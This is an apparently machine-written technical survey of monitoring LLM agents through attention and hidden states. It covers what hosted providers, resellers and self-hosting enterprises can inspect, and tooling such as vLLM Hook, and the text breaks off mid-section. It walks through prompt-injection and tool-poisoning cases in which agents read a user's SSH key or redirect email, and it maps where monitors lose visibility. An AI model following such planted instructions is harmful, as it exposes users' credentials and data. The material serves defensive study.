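# White-box monitoring of language model agents at inference time: what model providers and enterprises with open-weight models can inspect

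## What can be read while a model runs

White-box monitoring of a language model agent means using the model's internal values to check what the agent does, while the model runs and without altering it. An agent here is a language model that calls tools in a loop. It takes a request, calls other software to open a file or search a mailbox, reads the result and goes on to its next step. A defender with white-box access can see the values the model computes between its input and its output, while one with black-box access can only send in text and read the text that comes out.

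Most of the work in this field responds to one weakness, which is that language models do not reliably separate instructions from information. Agents take in a great deal of text that their users did not write, such as emails, web pages and tool descriptions, and any of it can contain instructions. *What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example. A user asks an agent to read the file /tmp/hello.txt, but an attacker has planted an instruction in an outside source that also reaches the agent. The agent drops the request and calls its file-reading tool, ReadFile, on ~/.ssh/id_rsa, which holds the user's private SSH key. Anyone who obtains that key can usually log in to the user's servers as the user. A log of the agent's actions would show a permitted tool reading the wrong file.

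### One step, from context to execution

The context is all the text that the model reads at one step. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, write it as

$$H_t = (T_u,\; A_{1:t-1},\; O_{1:t-1})$$

where $T_u$ is the user's task, $A$ stands for the agent's earlier actions and $O$ for the observations, meaning whatever the tools sent back. The model produces its next action from $H_t$. If the action contains a tool call (the name of a function and its arguments), other software executes the call and adds the result to the context for the next step. If it contains none, the agent stops and waits for the user. Real contexts also hold a system prompt, in which the developer sets general instructions, and a description of each tool.

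Before the model starts, there is only text to inspect. The agent's software collects this text, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client (the part of the agent's software that communicates with tool servers) requests a list of tools and receives their names, descriptions and argument formats. In the SSH case, the user's request and the planted instruction are both already in the context. Anyone who runs the agent can read them, but can't tell from the text alone which one the model will act on.

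In the next stage, prefill, the serving engine (software such as vLLM that runs the model efficiently for many requests) splits the context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model processes all of them together and produces the first token of its output. In doing so, it computes a vector for every token at every layer, called a hidden state or an activation, which is usually thousands of numbers long. The individual numbers rarely have a plain meaning, so a defender who wants to use hidden states trains a probe on them, which is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples which vectors go with attacks. Prefill also produces attention weights, which record how much each token draws on each earlier one.

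An agent's context grows with every step. The inference engine stores two vectors for each token at each layer, a key and a value, in what engineers call the KV cache, so it has to process only the new tokens at each step. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage*, call this append prefill and measured it in three sets of recorded agent sessions. The median history was about 77,000, 131,000 and 70,000 tokens long, and the median addition at each step was 901, 1,300 and 2,200 tokens respectively.

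The cache holds keys and values but no complete record of hidden states, so a probe that needs hidden states must collect them when the engine computes them. If a planted instruction arrived with a web page five steps ago, the probe must have collected its hidden states during that step. Tool descriptions can be even harder to monitor because they tend to stay the same from one session to the next. Under the MCP specification, servers should list tools in a fixed order, partly to make this cached context easier to reuse. An engine that shares its cache between sessions may never compute the hidden states of a poisoned description during the session that the defender is watching. Attention from new tokens to old text avoids this problem because the model computes it afresh from the cached keys.

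After prefill the model writes the rest of its output one token at a time, and each new token becomes input for the next. This phase is decoding, and it goes on, as *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) describes it, until the model produces a special end marker. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the engine picks one. The probability of a whole output $Y$ given an input $X$ is the product of these steps, in the notation of *PrefillShare* (2026):

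$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid X, y_{<t})$$

In a hypothetical example, at the start of the path argument the model assigns a probability of 0.93 to the first token of the SSH path and 0.04 to the first token of /tmp/hello.txt. A defender who sees these probabilities can tell that the model is very unlikely to choose the file the user asked for, but not why. The probabilities could have been much the same if the user had asked for the SSH key.

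The finished tool call is text again, with ReadFile as the tool and a path as its argument. The key has not been read yet. The client first has to recognise the call and pass it to the server, which opens the file, and then the contents enter the context. A monitor can last prevent the harm between the finished call and its execution, when the model has already computed everything that led to the call. Under the MCP specification, a person should also be able to deny the call at this point.

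### What one row of attention means

Attention is the operation through which a token's hidden state takes up information from other tokens. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer design behind most current language models, defines it as

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The model derives three vectors from each token's hidden state: a query, a key and a value. $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are these vectors stacked into matrices, and $d$ is the number of entries in each key. The product $QK^{\top}$ contains a score for every pair of query and key, with higher scores for better matches. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores in a moderate range, and the softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, if $d = 64$ and a token's raw scores for three tokens are 16, 8 and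 0, dividing by 8 gives 2, 1 and 0, and the softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model then multiplies each of the three value vectors by its weight and adds the results.

The attention weights are the output of the softmax, before the multiplication by $V$. Each row corresponds to one token and gives the share that each token in the context contributes to it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the row as a probability vector over the tokens that this token attends to. A mask sets the shares of later tokens to zero, so only the token itself and earlier tokens can contribute. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own matrix of weights. A model with 40 layers of 40 heads would produce 1,600 rows, each as long as the context, for every token it generates.

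In the SSH case, the relevant attention rows are those for the tool call. One row might put 0.35 on the planted instruction, 0.05 on the user's /tmp/hello.txt and 0.40 on the first token of the context, with the rest spread thinly. The 0.35 is the trace a defender hopes to find. The first token is probably an attention sink, a token that attracts a lot of attention whatever its meaning, so a defender who picked the largest number in the row would miss the planted instruction.

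Even a clean attention trace does not prove what caused a tool call. In *MINDGUARD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use attention to trace tool calls back to their sources. They acknowledge the debate over whether attention explains a model's decisions, and use it as a practical signal without settling the question. Gao and colleagues, whose AttnLocate system looks for the exact words that guided a call, also do not treat individual attention weights as explanations, and train a detector on combinations of them.

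Attention rows are less complete in some newer open-weight models. He and colleagues explain in their work on model serving that in the sparse-attention layers of the DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 series, a small component first selects a limited number of earlier tokens, and the model computes attention over only those. DeepSeek-V4 selects regions of text, such as 128 consecutive tokens, while other designs select single tokens. A row from a sparse-attention layer has no weight for text that wasn't selected, and in DeepSeek-V4 a single weight can cover both a short planted instruction and the harmless sentences around it. The published tests of MindGuard and AttnLocate don't include a model of this kind.

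### Two routes for planted text

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's instruction arrives in content that the agent fetches while it works. AttriGuard (He et al.) gives the example of an email assistant. The user asks for a summary of today's unread messages, and one of them contains an instruction to forward the user's passport number to an outside address. The attacker only has to send an email, without altering the user's prompt or the model. In the SSH case, the instruction could have come from a web page that the agent opened one step earlier.

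*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the weakness to the way agents handle input. Ordinary programs receive different kinds of input through separate interfaces, but an agent puts the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tools' output into one context, separated only by textual markers. The model processes it all as a single sequence, so text with less authority, such as a tool's output, can imitate text with more, such as the developer's instructions.

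Tool poisoning puts a malicious instruction in a tool's description. The security company Invariant Labs described the attack in its *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025), using the example of a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description contained an instruction to first read the user's SSH key and pass its contents in an extra argument called "sidenote". The coding agent Cursor complied when the company tested the attack on it. Cursor asked the user for confirmation, but its dialog left the key out of view.

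In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server with a tool for sending email and to a malicious server with the adding tool. The adding tool's description now contained an instruction to send all emails to the attacker's address. When the user asked Cursor to email someone else, it sent the email to the attacker. The attack did not require Cursor to call the adding tool.

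A malicious instruction in a tool's description can affect the model even if the model never calls that tool, because the client loads the descriptions of all connected tools into the context so that the model can choose among them. The tool's own code may be harmless. A monitor that looks for calls to suspicious tools will miss the attack if the model calls only trusted ones. Checking descriptions once, at installation, is also not enough, because a server can change them after approval, and the current MCP specification allows the list of tools to change over time.

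The SSH case is also difficult because the attack only changes which file the agent reads. The AttriGuard paper separates attacks like this, which only alter the arguments of a tool the task already requires, from attacks that need an extra tool, such as a money transfer during an email summary. Attacks that only alter arguments are the kind He and colleagues consider harder to stop in general, because taking tools away from the agent does not help when the user's task and the attacker's task need the same one.

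### Reading is not changing

Inference-time monitoring changes neither the model's weights nor the text it generates. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes its weights. Steering keeps the weights fixed but adds a vector to the hidden states during the run to push the generated text in some direction. If a defender switches off a pure monitor, the model should write the same tool call as it did with the monitor on.

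The response to an alarm is a separate decision. Blocking the call on the SSH key stops the action but doesn't change the text the model has already written. Other responses change the input the model works from afterwards. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) removes the suspected instruction from the context and revises the pending action so that the agent can continue the user's task.

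Reading a model's internals may require changes to the serving software, even when the model itself stays unchanged. Engines built for speed commonly compute attention in small blocks and discard the weights immediately, and they normally return only the finished output to the caller. An operator who wants attention weights or hidden states may have to use slower attention code or add code that copies the values out. Wang and colleagues call MindGuard non-invasive, which is fair for the model and the agent's architecture but may be optimistic for a busy production engine.

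### Where the defender stands

MindGuard and AttnLocate both need the attention matrices, and both are designed for two kinds of user. The first is a hosted provider, which runs a model on its own servers and sells access to it. Wang and colleagues treat this as MindGuard's primary use, in which the provider protects its proprietary model and offers the protection as an added service. The second is an organisation that runs an open-weight model itself. Gao and colleagues give the example of OpenHands, a coding agent, with a Llama model on local machines. The experiments directly cover only the second case, because both groups tested open-weight models, most of them with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters. It is an assumption that the results also hold for a provider's largest model.

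AttriGuard and AgentSentry assume a defender who cannot see inside the model. In AttriGuard, the defender administers the agent and can intercept its actions and tool results, but has only black-box access to the model, without its activations or attention. The paper justifies this assumption on the grounds that most modern agent systems use proprietary models. AgentSentry assumes that the agent runs locally and the model runs elsewhere, and its defender can see prompts, tool calls, tool results and pending actions, but not hidden states. Both systems rerun the model on altered input and check whether it still proposes the same tool call. Asking the agent for its reasons would take less computation, but the AttriGuard paper rejects this as unsafe because a model that has followed a planted instruction can also invent a justification for doing so.

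AgentSentry's threat model also leaves out malicious tool descriptions. If the instruction about the SSH key came in a tool description, Zhang and colleagues' results would not show whether AgentSentry could stop the attack.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Monitors of either kind usually produce a score for each tool call, and the defender chooses a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. Suppose a monitor scores ten calls. The five attacks score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and the five harmless calls score 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

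The true-positive rate is the share of attacks that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless calls that it flags. Both depend on the threshold:

| Threshold | Attacks flagged | True-positive rate | Harmless calls flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

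AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless call, so it does not depend on the threshold. The five attacks and five harmless calls form 25 pairs, and the attack scores higher in 22 of them. The exceptions are the attack at 0.60 against the harmless call at 0.70, and the attack at 0.30 against the harmless calls at 0.70 and 0.40. The AUROC is 22/25, or 0.88. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0. A high AUROC does not guarantee that any threshold is good enough to use, since a defender can run the monitor at only one threshold at a time.

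The two rates and the AUROC also do not reflect how common attacks are. Half of the ten calls were attacks. If only one call in a thousand were an attack, the threshold of 0.50 would produce about 200 false alarms for every actual attack and would still miss one attack in five.

A monitor's false-positive rate also depends on what the testers count as an attack. In MindGuard's evaluation, Wang and colleagues count a call as positive only if the poisoned description changed it. If the description is present but the model ignores it, they label the call as normal and count an alarm as a false positive. A filter that scans text for planted instructions would raise that alarm correctly, given its purpose. MindGuard and the filter can therefore receive very different false-positive rates on the same data even when both correctly detect what they were built to find.

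## Listing what each party can see

Defenders can build a monitor only from values they can read, and what they can read depends mostly on who runs the serving engine. The company that runs it can in principle record everything the model computes. Everyone else can read only what that company's interface returns.

The table compares five positions. The first is a laboratory that serves its own model, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The second is a cloud company that resells such a model, as Amazon does with Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock. The third is a customer who calls either of them over the network. The fourth is a customer who uses a managed endpoint for open weights, choosing a model whose weights anyone can download while a hosting company runs the engine. The fifth is an enterprise that runs open weights on hardware it controls.

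| | Laboratory serving its own model | Cloud company reselling it | Customer of a hosted interface | Customer of a managed open-weight endpoint | Enterprise on its own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Yes | Receives the request; the contract decides who may read it | What it sent, minus any encrypted items | What it sent | Yes |
| Reasoning text | Yes | Depends on who runs the engine | A summary or nothing; the full text only in encrypted form | In full, if the host passes it on | Yes |
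| Tool calls and arguments | Yes | Pass through its interface | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Results of provider-run tools | Yes | Depends on who runs the tool | Some in full, some encrypted | Depends on the host | Not applicable, unless it uses outside tools |
| Token probabilities | Yes | Depends on who runs the engine | Sometimes, for the visible answer | Depends on the host | Yes |
| Hidden states and attention | Yes, with changes to the engine | Depends on who runs the engine | No | Normally no | Yes, with changes to the engine |

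The entries for the laboratory and the self-hosting enterprise follow from the fact that each runs the engine itself, although internal rules may still keep most employees from seeing the data. The customer column is based on documentation that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026. It may not apply to Google's Gemini or to OpenAI models on Microsoft Azure, so customers of those services should check every row against their provider's own documents.

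### Reasoning text

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or call a tool. This text could help a monitor; in the SSH case, it might show that a web page asked for the key. Customers of the two laboratories do not receive the reasoning.

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, in a version that covers GPT-5.5, the interface does not expose raw reasoning tokens. A customer can request a summary, but may have to verify its organisation with OpenAI first. The response also reports the number of reasoning tokens. In the guide's example, reasoning took up 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens, so the customer would see about 14% of the output.

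Anthropic goes a little further in hiding the text. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the customer gets either a summary written by a different model or an empty field. The empty field is the default on the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, and no setting returns the raw text. The response also includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer sends back unchanged with the next request. The server then decrypts it so that the model can continue its reasoning. Customers can't reliably get the raw text by asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer, because on several recent models the interface may refuse such a request.

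In *the text in claude codes extended thinking*, McCanna describes opening the session logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and finding an encrypted string of 600 characters where he expected the reasoning. He warns against promising anyone an audit trail based on these logs. He also reports that the full text is available under an enterprise agreement. A customer who plans to rely on that access should get it confirmed in writing, since Anthropic's current page lists no setting for it.

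Summaries are an imperfect substitute for the full reasoning. Anthropic describes them as preserving the key ideas, but a monitor may depend on a detail, such as a passing mention of where an instruction came from. Summaries can also be missing. According to a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, this was known behaviour for the older o3 models, particularly when the request included tools. An agent's requests nearly always include tools. The same reply mentioned an improved summary system for GPT-5 models.

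A customer may also be able to read less of a model's reasoning after upgrading to a newer version. On Bedrock, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, whereas the Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. A monitor that read the full reasoning would have lost that input after the upgrade.

### Results of provider-run tools

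ReadFile in the SSH case runs on the customer's side, so the customer's software handles the result before it reaches the model. For web search, the provider often runs the search on its own servers and puts the results straight into the context.

With Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the customer can read the address, title and age of each page. The page's text comes back encrypted, and the customer again returns it with the next request. If the model cites a page, the customer also sees up to 150 characters of the cited passage, but a model that follows a planted instruction will not necessarily cite it. In newer versions of the tool, Claude writes code to filter the results before they enter the context, so even a customer who had the whole page could not tell which part the model read.

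The customer can open the same address and will often see the text that the search tool retrieved. But the page may have changed since then, and a malicious site can show the search tool different text from what it shows everyone else.

OpenAI returns more. Its *Input Items* lists options for including the results of web and file searches and the output of code that the model ran on OpenAI's servers. The customer has to request these, so a log that uses the default settings may lack them. The name of the option doesn't make clear whether a returned search result contains all the text that the model read, so this is worth testing.

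Encrypted results undermine even monitors designed for customers. AgentSentry has to read the text that tools return in order to clean it. Zhang and colleagues write that the application can see this text in many deployments, which is reasonable where the tools are the customer's own. If the provider runs the search and encrypts the text, AgentSentry can't read it and so can't clean it. The customer can avoid the problem by running its own search tool and passing the results to the model as text. Anthropic's *Search results* describes a format for this that keeps the citations.

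### Compressed history

Long agent sessions outgrow the context window, so providers offer compaction, which replaces older turns with something shorter. In OpenAI's version, the server returns an encrypted item that OpenAI describes as "not intended to be human-interpretable". The customer may then delete everything before the item, which OpenAI suggests doing to keep requests small. If the deleted part included text planted by an attacker and the customer kept no other copy, the customer no longer has a readable record of the attack.

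When a customer adds a tool during a conversation, OpenAI's automatic compaction also saves the tool's declaration inside the encrypted item, and the model can keep calling the tool from there. A poisoned description would survive compaction too. To guard against this, the customer should save every tool description in plain text when it adds the tool, and save the old turns before deleting them.

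Anthropic's version leaves more to read, because the server returns a block that contains the summary, by default once the input reaches 150,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Compaction* as it stood in May 2026. The summary may still omit where an instruction came from, which is what a monitor needs most. The default prompt calls for the state of the task, the next steps and what the model has learned. A model that has already accepted a planted instruction could list it as a next step without mentioning the web page it came from, and from then on the instruction would appear in the model's own words. A customer can request the source of each instruction by replacing the prompt or, as Anthropic's *Compaction overview* notes, by writing its own summariser.

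A milder form of this problem occurs when a customer has old tool results cleared from the history as it grows, an option described in Anthropic's *Context editing*. The customer's own transcript still contains the cleared text, so it no longer matches the model's input at a given step. A monitor that searches the transcript for planted text could then attribute the model's behavior to a passage that was no longer in the context.

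### Rerunning a step with altered text

The reruns in AttriGuard and AgentSentry need an interface that accepts altered input, and customers using some Claude models can no longer assume they have one.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the restriction. When a customer sends back an encrypted block of reasoning, the interface checks that the system prompt, tools and messages before it have not changed since the model produced it. If they have, the request fails unless the customer has chosen to have the affected blocks dropped. Anthropic introduced the check because people were editing earlier turns to make Claude decrypt and print its reasoning, which they could then use to train other models. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. It also covers accounts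 on Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry.

How much this limits a monitor depends on where the planted text is. If it arrived in the latest tool result, no reasoning block follows it yet, and the monitor can alter it. If it arrived five steps ago, altering it makes every later block fail the check. The monitor can have those blocks dropped, but then the second run lacks both the planted text and the model's earlier reasoning, and either omission could explain a different tool call. A third run with the original text but without the blocks would make the test fairer, though it would require more computation.

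Runs also differ by chance. Recent Claude models accept only the default temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is), so a customer cannot make two runs more alike by lowering it. To allow for some of this variation, He et al. compare the intent of two calls instead of their exact wording.

### Token probabilities

Providers usually report probabilities as logarithms, or logprobs. OpenAI's *websocket events* lists an option to include them with assistant messages. That may not help in the SSH case, where the defender wants the probability of a file path inside a tool call, because OpenAI's format treats tool calls and messages as separate items and the option's description mentions only messages. Some reasoning models may not support the option at all. The quickest way to find out is to send a test request that includes a tool call to the exact model in use.

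Even complete probabilities for the tool call would reveal less with a reasoning model. The model may choose the SSH key during its hidden reasoning, so the probability of the path could be close to 1 by the time the model writes it. An enterprise that runs the engine itself can also record probabilities for the reasoning and look for the point where the path first became likely.

### When a cloud company resells the model

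When a cloud company resells a model, requests go to the cloud company's interface first. In the example in AWS's *Compaction*, the customer sends its messages to Amazon's Bedrock service, which returns the model's output. The reseller therefore handles the context and the tool calls, whatever its policy on reading them.

It is harder to establish whether the laboratory sees them too. Some of the laboratory's controls also operate on cloud platforms. Anthropic's check on edited conversations applies on all three large clouds, and for many Claude models an encrypted block of reasoning from one platform works on another, so the software on each platform must be able to decrypt such blocks. But the software could do all this without sending anything to Anthropic, so Anthropic's employees may not be able to read a Bedrock customer's prompts. That depends on who operates the servers and on the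 terms of the service, which a customer has to look up for the particular product. The product's name sometimes indicates the operator. For example, Anthropic's documentation calls one offering "Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)", which suggests that Google operates it.

A laboratory that runs white-box probes on its own servers may not have installed them on a reseller's servers. A customer who switches from the laboratory to the reseller could therefore lose a layer of monitoring without any change in the model's answers.

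### Retention and confidential computing

Under a zero data retention arrangement, the provider does not store a customer's data after returning the response. The inference engine still needs readable text to process the request. A provider could run a probe on the hidden states during the request and discard them afterwards.

Encrypted reasoning becomes a problem if somebody later has to investigate an incident. Suppose a customer discovers that its agent opened an SSH key a week ago. The customer has its own transcript and the encrypted reasoning, but not the decryption key. The provider has the decryption key but may no longer have the context. Neither can then read the reasoning alone, and the ordinary interface gives them no way to decrypt it together.

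A zero-retention arrangement may also not cover every feature. Anthropic's web search qualifies, except when Claude filters the results with code or when the search runs on a group of models that Anthropic calls Covered Models. These exceptions matter to defenders because they determine what an investigator could recover and what an outsider could steal.

Confidential computing uses processor features to keep a program's memory encrypted while the program runs, so that the machine's operator cannot read it from outside. The customer can usually also verify which software is running. The engine still computes hidden states and attention as usual inside the protected area, so a monitor that needs them must run there too. The operator sees only what the software sends out, perhaps a score for each tool call. An enterprise that rents hardware can use this to prevent the cloud company from reading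 the model's internals while keeping its own white-box access. A hosted provider that uses it to block its own access has to build any monitor into the protected software from the start.

### Open weights on someone else's servers

On a managed endpoint, the customer can often read the reasoning, because open-weight models do not encrypt it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the company's open-weight gpt-oss models write their raw reasoning to a separate channel called "analysis". Chat Completions, a widely copied interface format, has no official specification for passing this channel on, so hosts may handle it differently. The guide also tells developers to drop old analysis messages from the context once the model has given a final answer, so a monitoring system that needs these messages has to save them before they are dropped.

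The host of an open-weight model can read its hidden states and attention, while the customer normally gets only text. But the customer can also download the weights, run the saved context through its own copy and read the attention there, which customers of Claude or GPT-6 can't do. The values will be close to the host's only if both use the same version of the weights, numerical precision and context formatting. Hosts often compress models to save memory, so the two may not match. Rerunning the context may still be good enough for investigating an incident afterwards. To block calls in real time, the customer would have to run the model a second time for every step, so it might as well host the model itself.

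### Who could have caught the SSH key

Suppose the agent used a browsing tool on the customer's machine to fetch the web page with the planted instruction. The customer could see the planted text, because the page passed through its software on the way to the model. It could also see the agent's call, which contains the path to the key in plain text. To tell whether the text led to the call, the customer would have to rerun the step without the text or hope that a summary of the model's reasoning mentions it.

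The laboratory can also see the page and the call, and it can read the attention between them. It could run MindGuard, and Wang and colleagues point out that the end user does not have to install it. But the laboratory does not control ReadFile, so once it has returned the call, only the customer's software can refuse to execute it. Unless the system prompt includes the rule, the laboratory may also not know that the customer forbids its agents to open key files.

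If the page came through Anthropic's own search tool, the customer would see a list of addresses and titles followed by a call to open an SSH key. The customer could block the call with a simple rule against reading key files, but could not tell which page caused it, or whether any page did. A reseller could link the call to a page in the same way as the laboratory, but only if it runs the engine rather than just forwarding requests.

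On a managed endpoint, the customer could notice both the text and the call. The host could trace the call to the text immediately, and the customer could do so later with its own copy of the weights. Only the enterprise running the model on its own hardware could notice the text, trace the call to it and stop the call without anyone else's cooperation.

### Questions that settle the access level

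A defender can place most deployments in the table by answering these questions for the exact model and product in use:

- Who runs the serving engine, and can the defender change its software? If not, monitors that need hidden states or attention are up to the operator.
- Can the defender download the same weights and replay a saved context?
- Which tools run on the provider's servers, and does the text they put into the context come back in readable form?
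- Does the reasoning come back in full, as a summary or only encrypted?
- Does a test request return token probabilities for the arguments of a tool call?
- Can the server compress or clear old turns, and who keeps a plain copy from before?
- Does the interface accept a rerun in which a tool result from several steps ago has changed?
- What does the operator store, for how long and with what exceptions, and does a second company receive a copy?

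## Getting internal signals out of a serving engine

An enterprise that runs an open-weight model itself is free to inspect everything the model computes, but the values it wants may not be available. Serving engines get much of their speed by discarding intermediate results early, and the fastest attention code never produces the full matrix of attention weights. A monitor has to make the engine keep these values, copy them out, or recompute them.

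### Why the attention weights are missing

Eager attention is a direct implementation of the attention formula. It computes a score for every pair of tokens and writes the scores to the GPU's main memory. Then it reads them back to apply the softmax, writes out the resulting weights, and reads those back to multiply them by the value vectors. With 100,000 tokens, each head has 10 billion pairs, and the GPU spends much of its time moving numbers to and from memory.

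Fast attention code such as FlashAttention combines these operations in one GPU program, a fused kernel, which works through the context in blocks:

1. It loads a block of keys and values into a small, fast memory on the chip.
2. It computes the scores for this block and exponentiates them, after subtracting the largest score so far.
3. It adds the exponentials to a running sum. It also multiplies the value vectors by them and adds the results to a running total.
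4. It discards the scores and loads the next block. If that block contains a larger score, it rescales the sum and the total to match.
5. After the last block, it divides the total by the sum and writes out the finished vector.

In the earlier example, three tokens have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0. If the first block holds the first two, their exponentials after subtracting the largest score are 1 and 0.37, so the running sum is 1.37 and the first token's share would be 0.73. The second block adds 0.14, which brings the sum to 1.50 and the first token's share to 0.67. But by then the kernel has discarded the first token's score. It divides the accumulated output by 1.50 and gets the correct result without storing 0.67.

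With fused kernels, a tool that only copies values out of memory can't recover attention weights. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* acknowledges that neither DMI, a research tool for capturing model internals, nor vLLM's own extraction feature can capture them unless somebody changes the attention code.

Hidden states are easier to extract, because each layer writes its output to memory for the next layer to read. The engine soon reuses that memory, so a monitor has to copy the vectors to other storage first.

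### What storing everything would cost

An operator can switch back to eager attention and keep the matrices. The memory this takes grows with the square of the context length. For a model with 336 heads, such as the small Qwen2 model with 28 layers of 12 heads, full maps of $T$ tokens at 2 bytes a value need

$$336 \times T^2 \times 2 \text{ bytes}$$

The table compares this with smaller signals from the same model, whose hidden states have 1,536 numbers each.

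| Signal | 2,048 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention maps, all heads | 2.8 GB | 6.7 TB |
| One attention row per head | 1.4 MB | 67 MB |
| Hidden states of all tokens, 4 layers | 25 MB | 1.2 GB |
| Hidden state of one token, 4 layers | 12 kB | 12 kB |

In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) measured peak memory use for their detector AttnDA at 2,048 tokens. The peak was 1.7 GB in normal operation, 9.6 GB with attention maps and 2.2 GB with hidden states. The maps therefore added 7.9 GB, nearly three times the figure in the table.

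The study doesn't name the model, but it probably has more than 336 heads. One of the five models in the study is Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. Full attention maps for those 1,024 heads take 8.6 GB, or 8.0 in the binary gigabytes that many memory tools report. Its hidden states take about 0.5 GB, which also matches the measured increase. Its weights take about 16 GB at 16 bits, so if this was the model, the measured peaks would have to exclude them.

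The 6.7 TB figure applies when the engine processes all 100,000 tokens from scratch. If the earlier context is cached and a tool result adds 1,000 tokens, eager attention computes 1,000 new rows per head, which still take 67 GB across all 336 heads. During decoding, each token adds only one row per head, which takes the 67 MB shown in the table. Even if the engine stores one layer at a time, the full maps of a single 12-head layer still take 240 GB at 100,000 tokens.

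Eager attention is still reasonable for experiments on short inputs. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared five ways of detecting prompt injection on two open-weight models. They used eager attention only for Attention Tracker, which measures how much attention the user's request receives. For the other four, they kept optimised attention wherever it still gave access to the values the method needed.

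### Computing only the rows a detector needs

Many detectors need only a few rows of the attention map. Attention Tracker and AttnDA use only the last input token's row, yet the code that Kawasaki and Lee measured stored the full maps. They leave computing only that row as a future improvement.

Such a version would recompute the row of attention weights for the token of interest from its query and the cached keys. This repeats roughly half of the attention work for that token, since it needs the scores but not the weighted sum of value vectors. The extra time should be small for one row per step. A monitor that needs a row for every token of a tool call has to repeat the computation 30 or 50 times.

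Some fused kernels can also return the logarithm of the softmax denominator for each row. A monitor can use this number to compute the attention weight on any single token without processing the rest of the context. In the SSH case, it could check the attention on a suspicious 50-token passage using only those 50 keys.

The monitor also needs the correct token positions for the user's request and the tool result. Kawasaki and Lee found that the original Attention Tracker code added a start marker twice for four of their five models. The extra marker shifted every later token by one position, so the code assigned some attention to the wrong text. An error like this produces no warning, and the scores still look plausible.

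### vLLM Hook

IBM researchers released the first version of vLLM Hook, an open-source plugin for vLLM, in March 2026. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes its current form. The plugin's passive mode copies selected internal values, which is enough for monitoring, and its active mode is for steering.

A configuration file names the model and the values to collect. The example for IBM's Granite 3.1 8B model lists 41 attention heads in layers 6 to 19 and selects only the last token's query. A component called a worker runs inside vLLM and copies the queries and keys for these heads during the forward pass. An analyzer then recomputes the attention weights from the copies and turns them into a score, in this case the share of attention that goes to the instruction. Another worker copies hidden states, and one of the plugin's demonstrations feeds them to a probe that estimates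 whether an agent's next action will follow an instruction planted in a tool result.

The copying has to fit in with another optimisation. To save time, vLLM records the series of GPU operations for a step once and replays the recording, known as a CUDA graph. Ordinary Python hooks do not run during the replay. Version 1 of the plugin therefore reserves fixed buffers and builds the copying into the graph itself. The ordinary hooks still work in vLLM's eager mode, which turns the graphs off. (Eager mode is separate from eager attention, and an engine in eager mode can still use a fused attention kernel.)

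In *vLLM.hook*, a slide deck for ICML, Ko and Chen (2026) report that a run of the Granite model took 1.060 seconds on plain vLLM and 1.072 seconds with Attention Tracker running through the plugin, an increase of about 1%. Asking the same model to check the input in a separate call took 1.153 seconds, 9% more than plain vLLM. Steering, which they tested on a different model, raised the runtime from 2.672 to 2.712 seconds.

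These figures are encouraging, but the slides don't give the prompt length or the number of simultaneous requests. The overhead could be different for an agent with 100,000 tokens of context on a busy server. The comparison with a separate call uses an 8-billion-parameter model as the checker, and a smaller guard model might take less time.

Copying the keys can be slow when contexts are long. In a layer with eight key heads of 128 numbers each, the keys for 100,000 tokens take about 205 MB at 16 bits, while the attention row for one head takes 0.2 MB. Computing the row on the GPU and copying only the result moves much less data than copying the keys and computing the row elsewhere.

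### Glassbox

Glassbox, also from March 2026, extracts compact summaries of rows or matrices instead of copying them. A post on the vLLM project's blog describes it as a vLLM plugin that includes new research by Red Hat AI's safety team.

The plugin relies on a property of matrix multiplication. The score matrix $S = QK^{\top}$ is enormous, but multiplying it by a vector $v$ doesn't require building it:

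$$Sv = Q\,(K^{\top}v)$$

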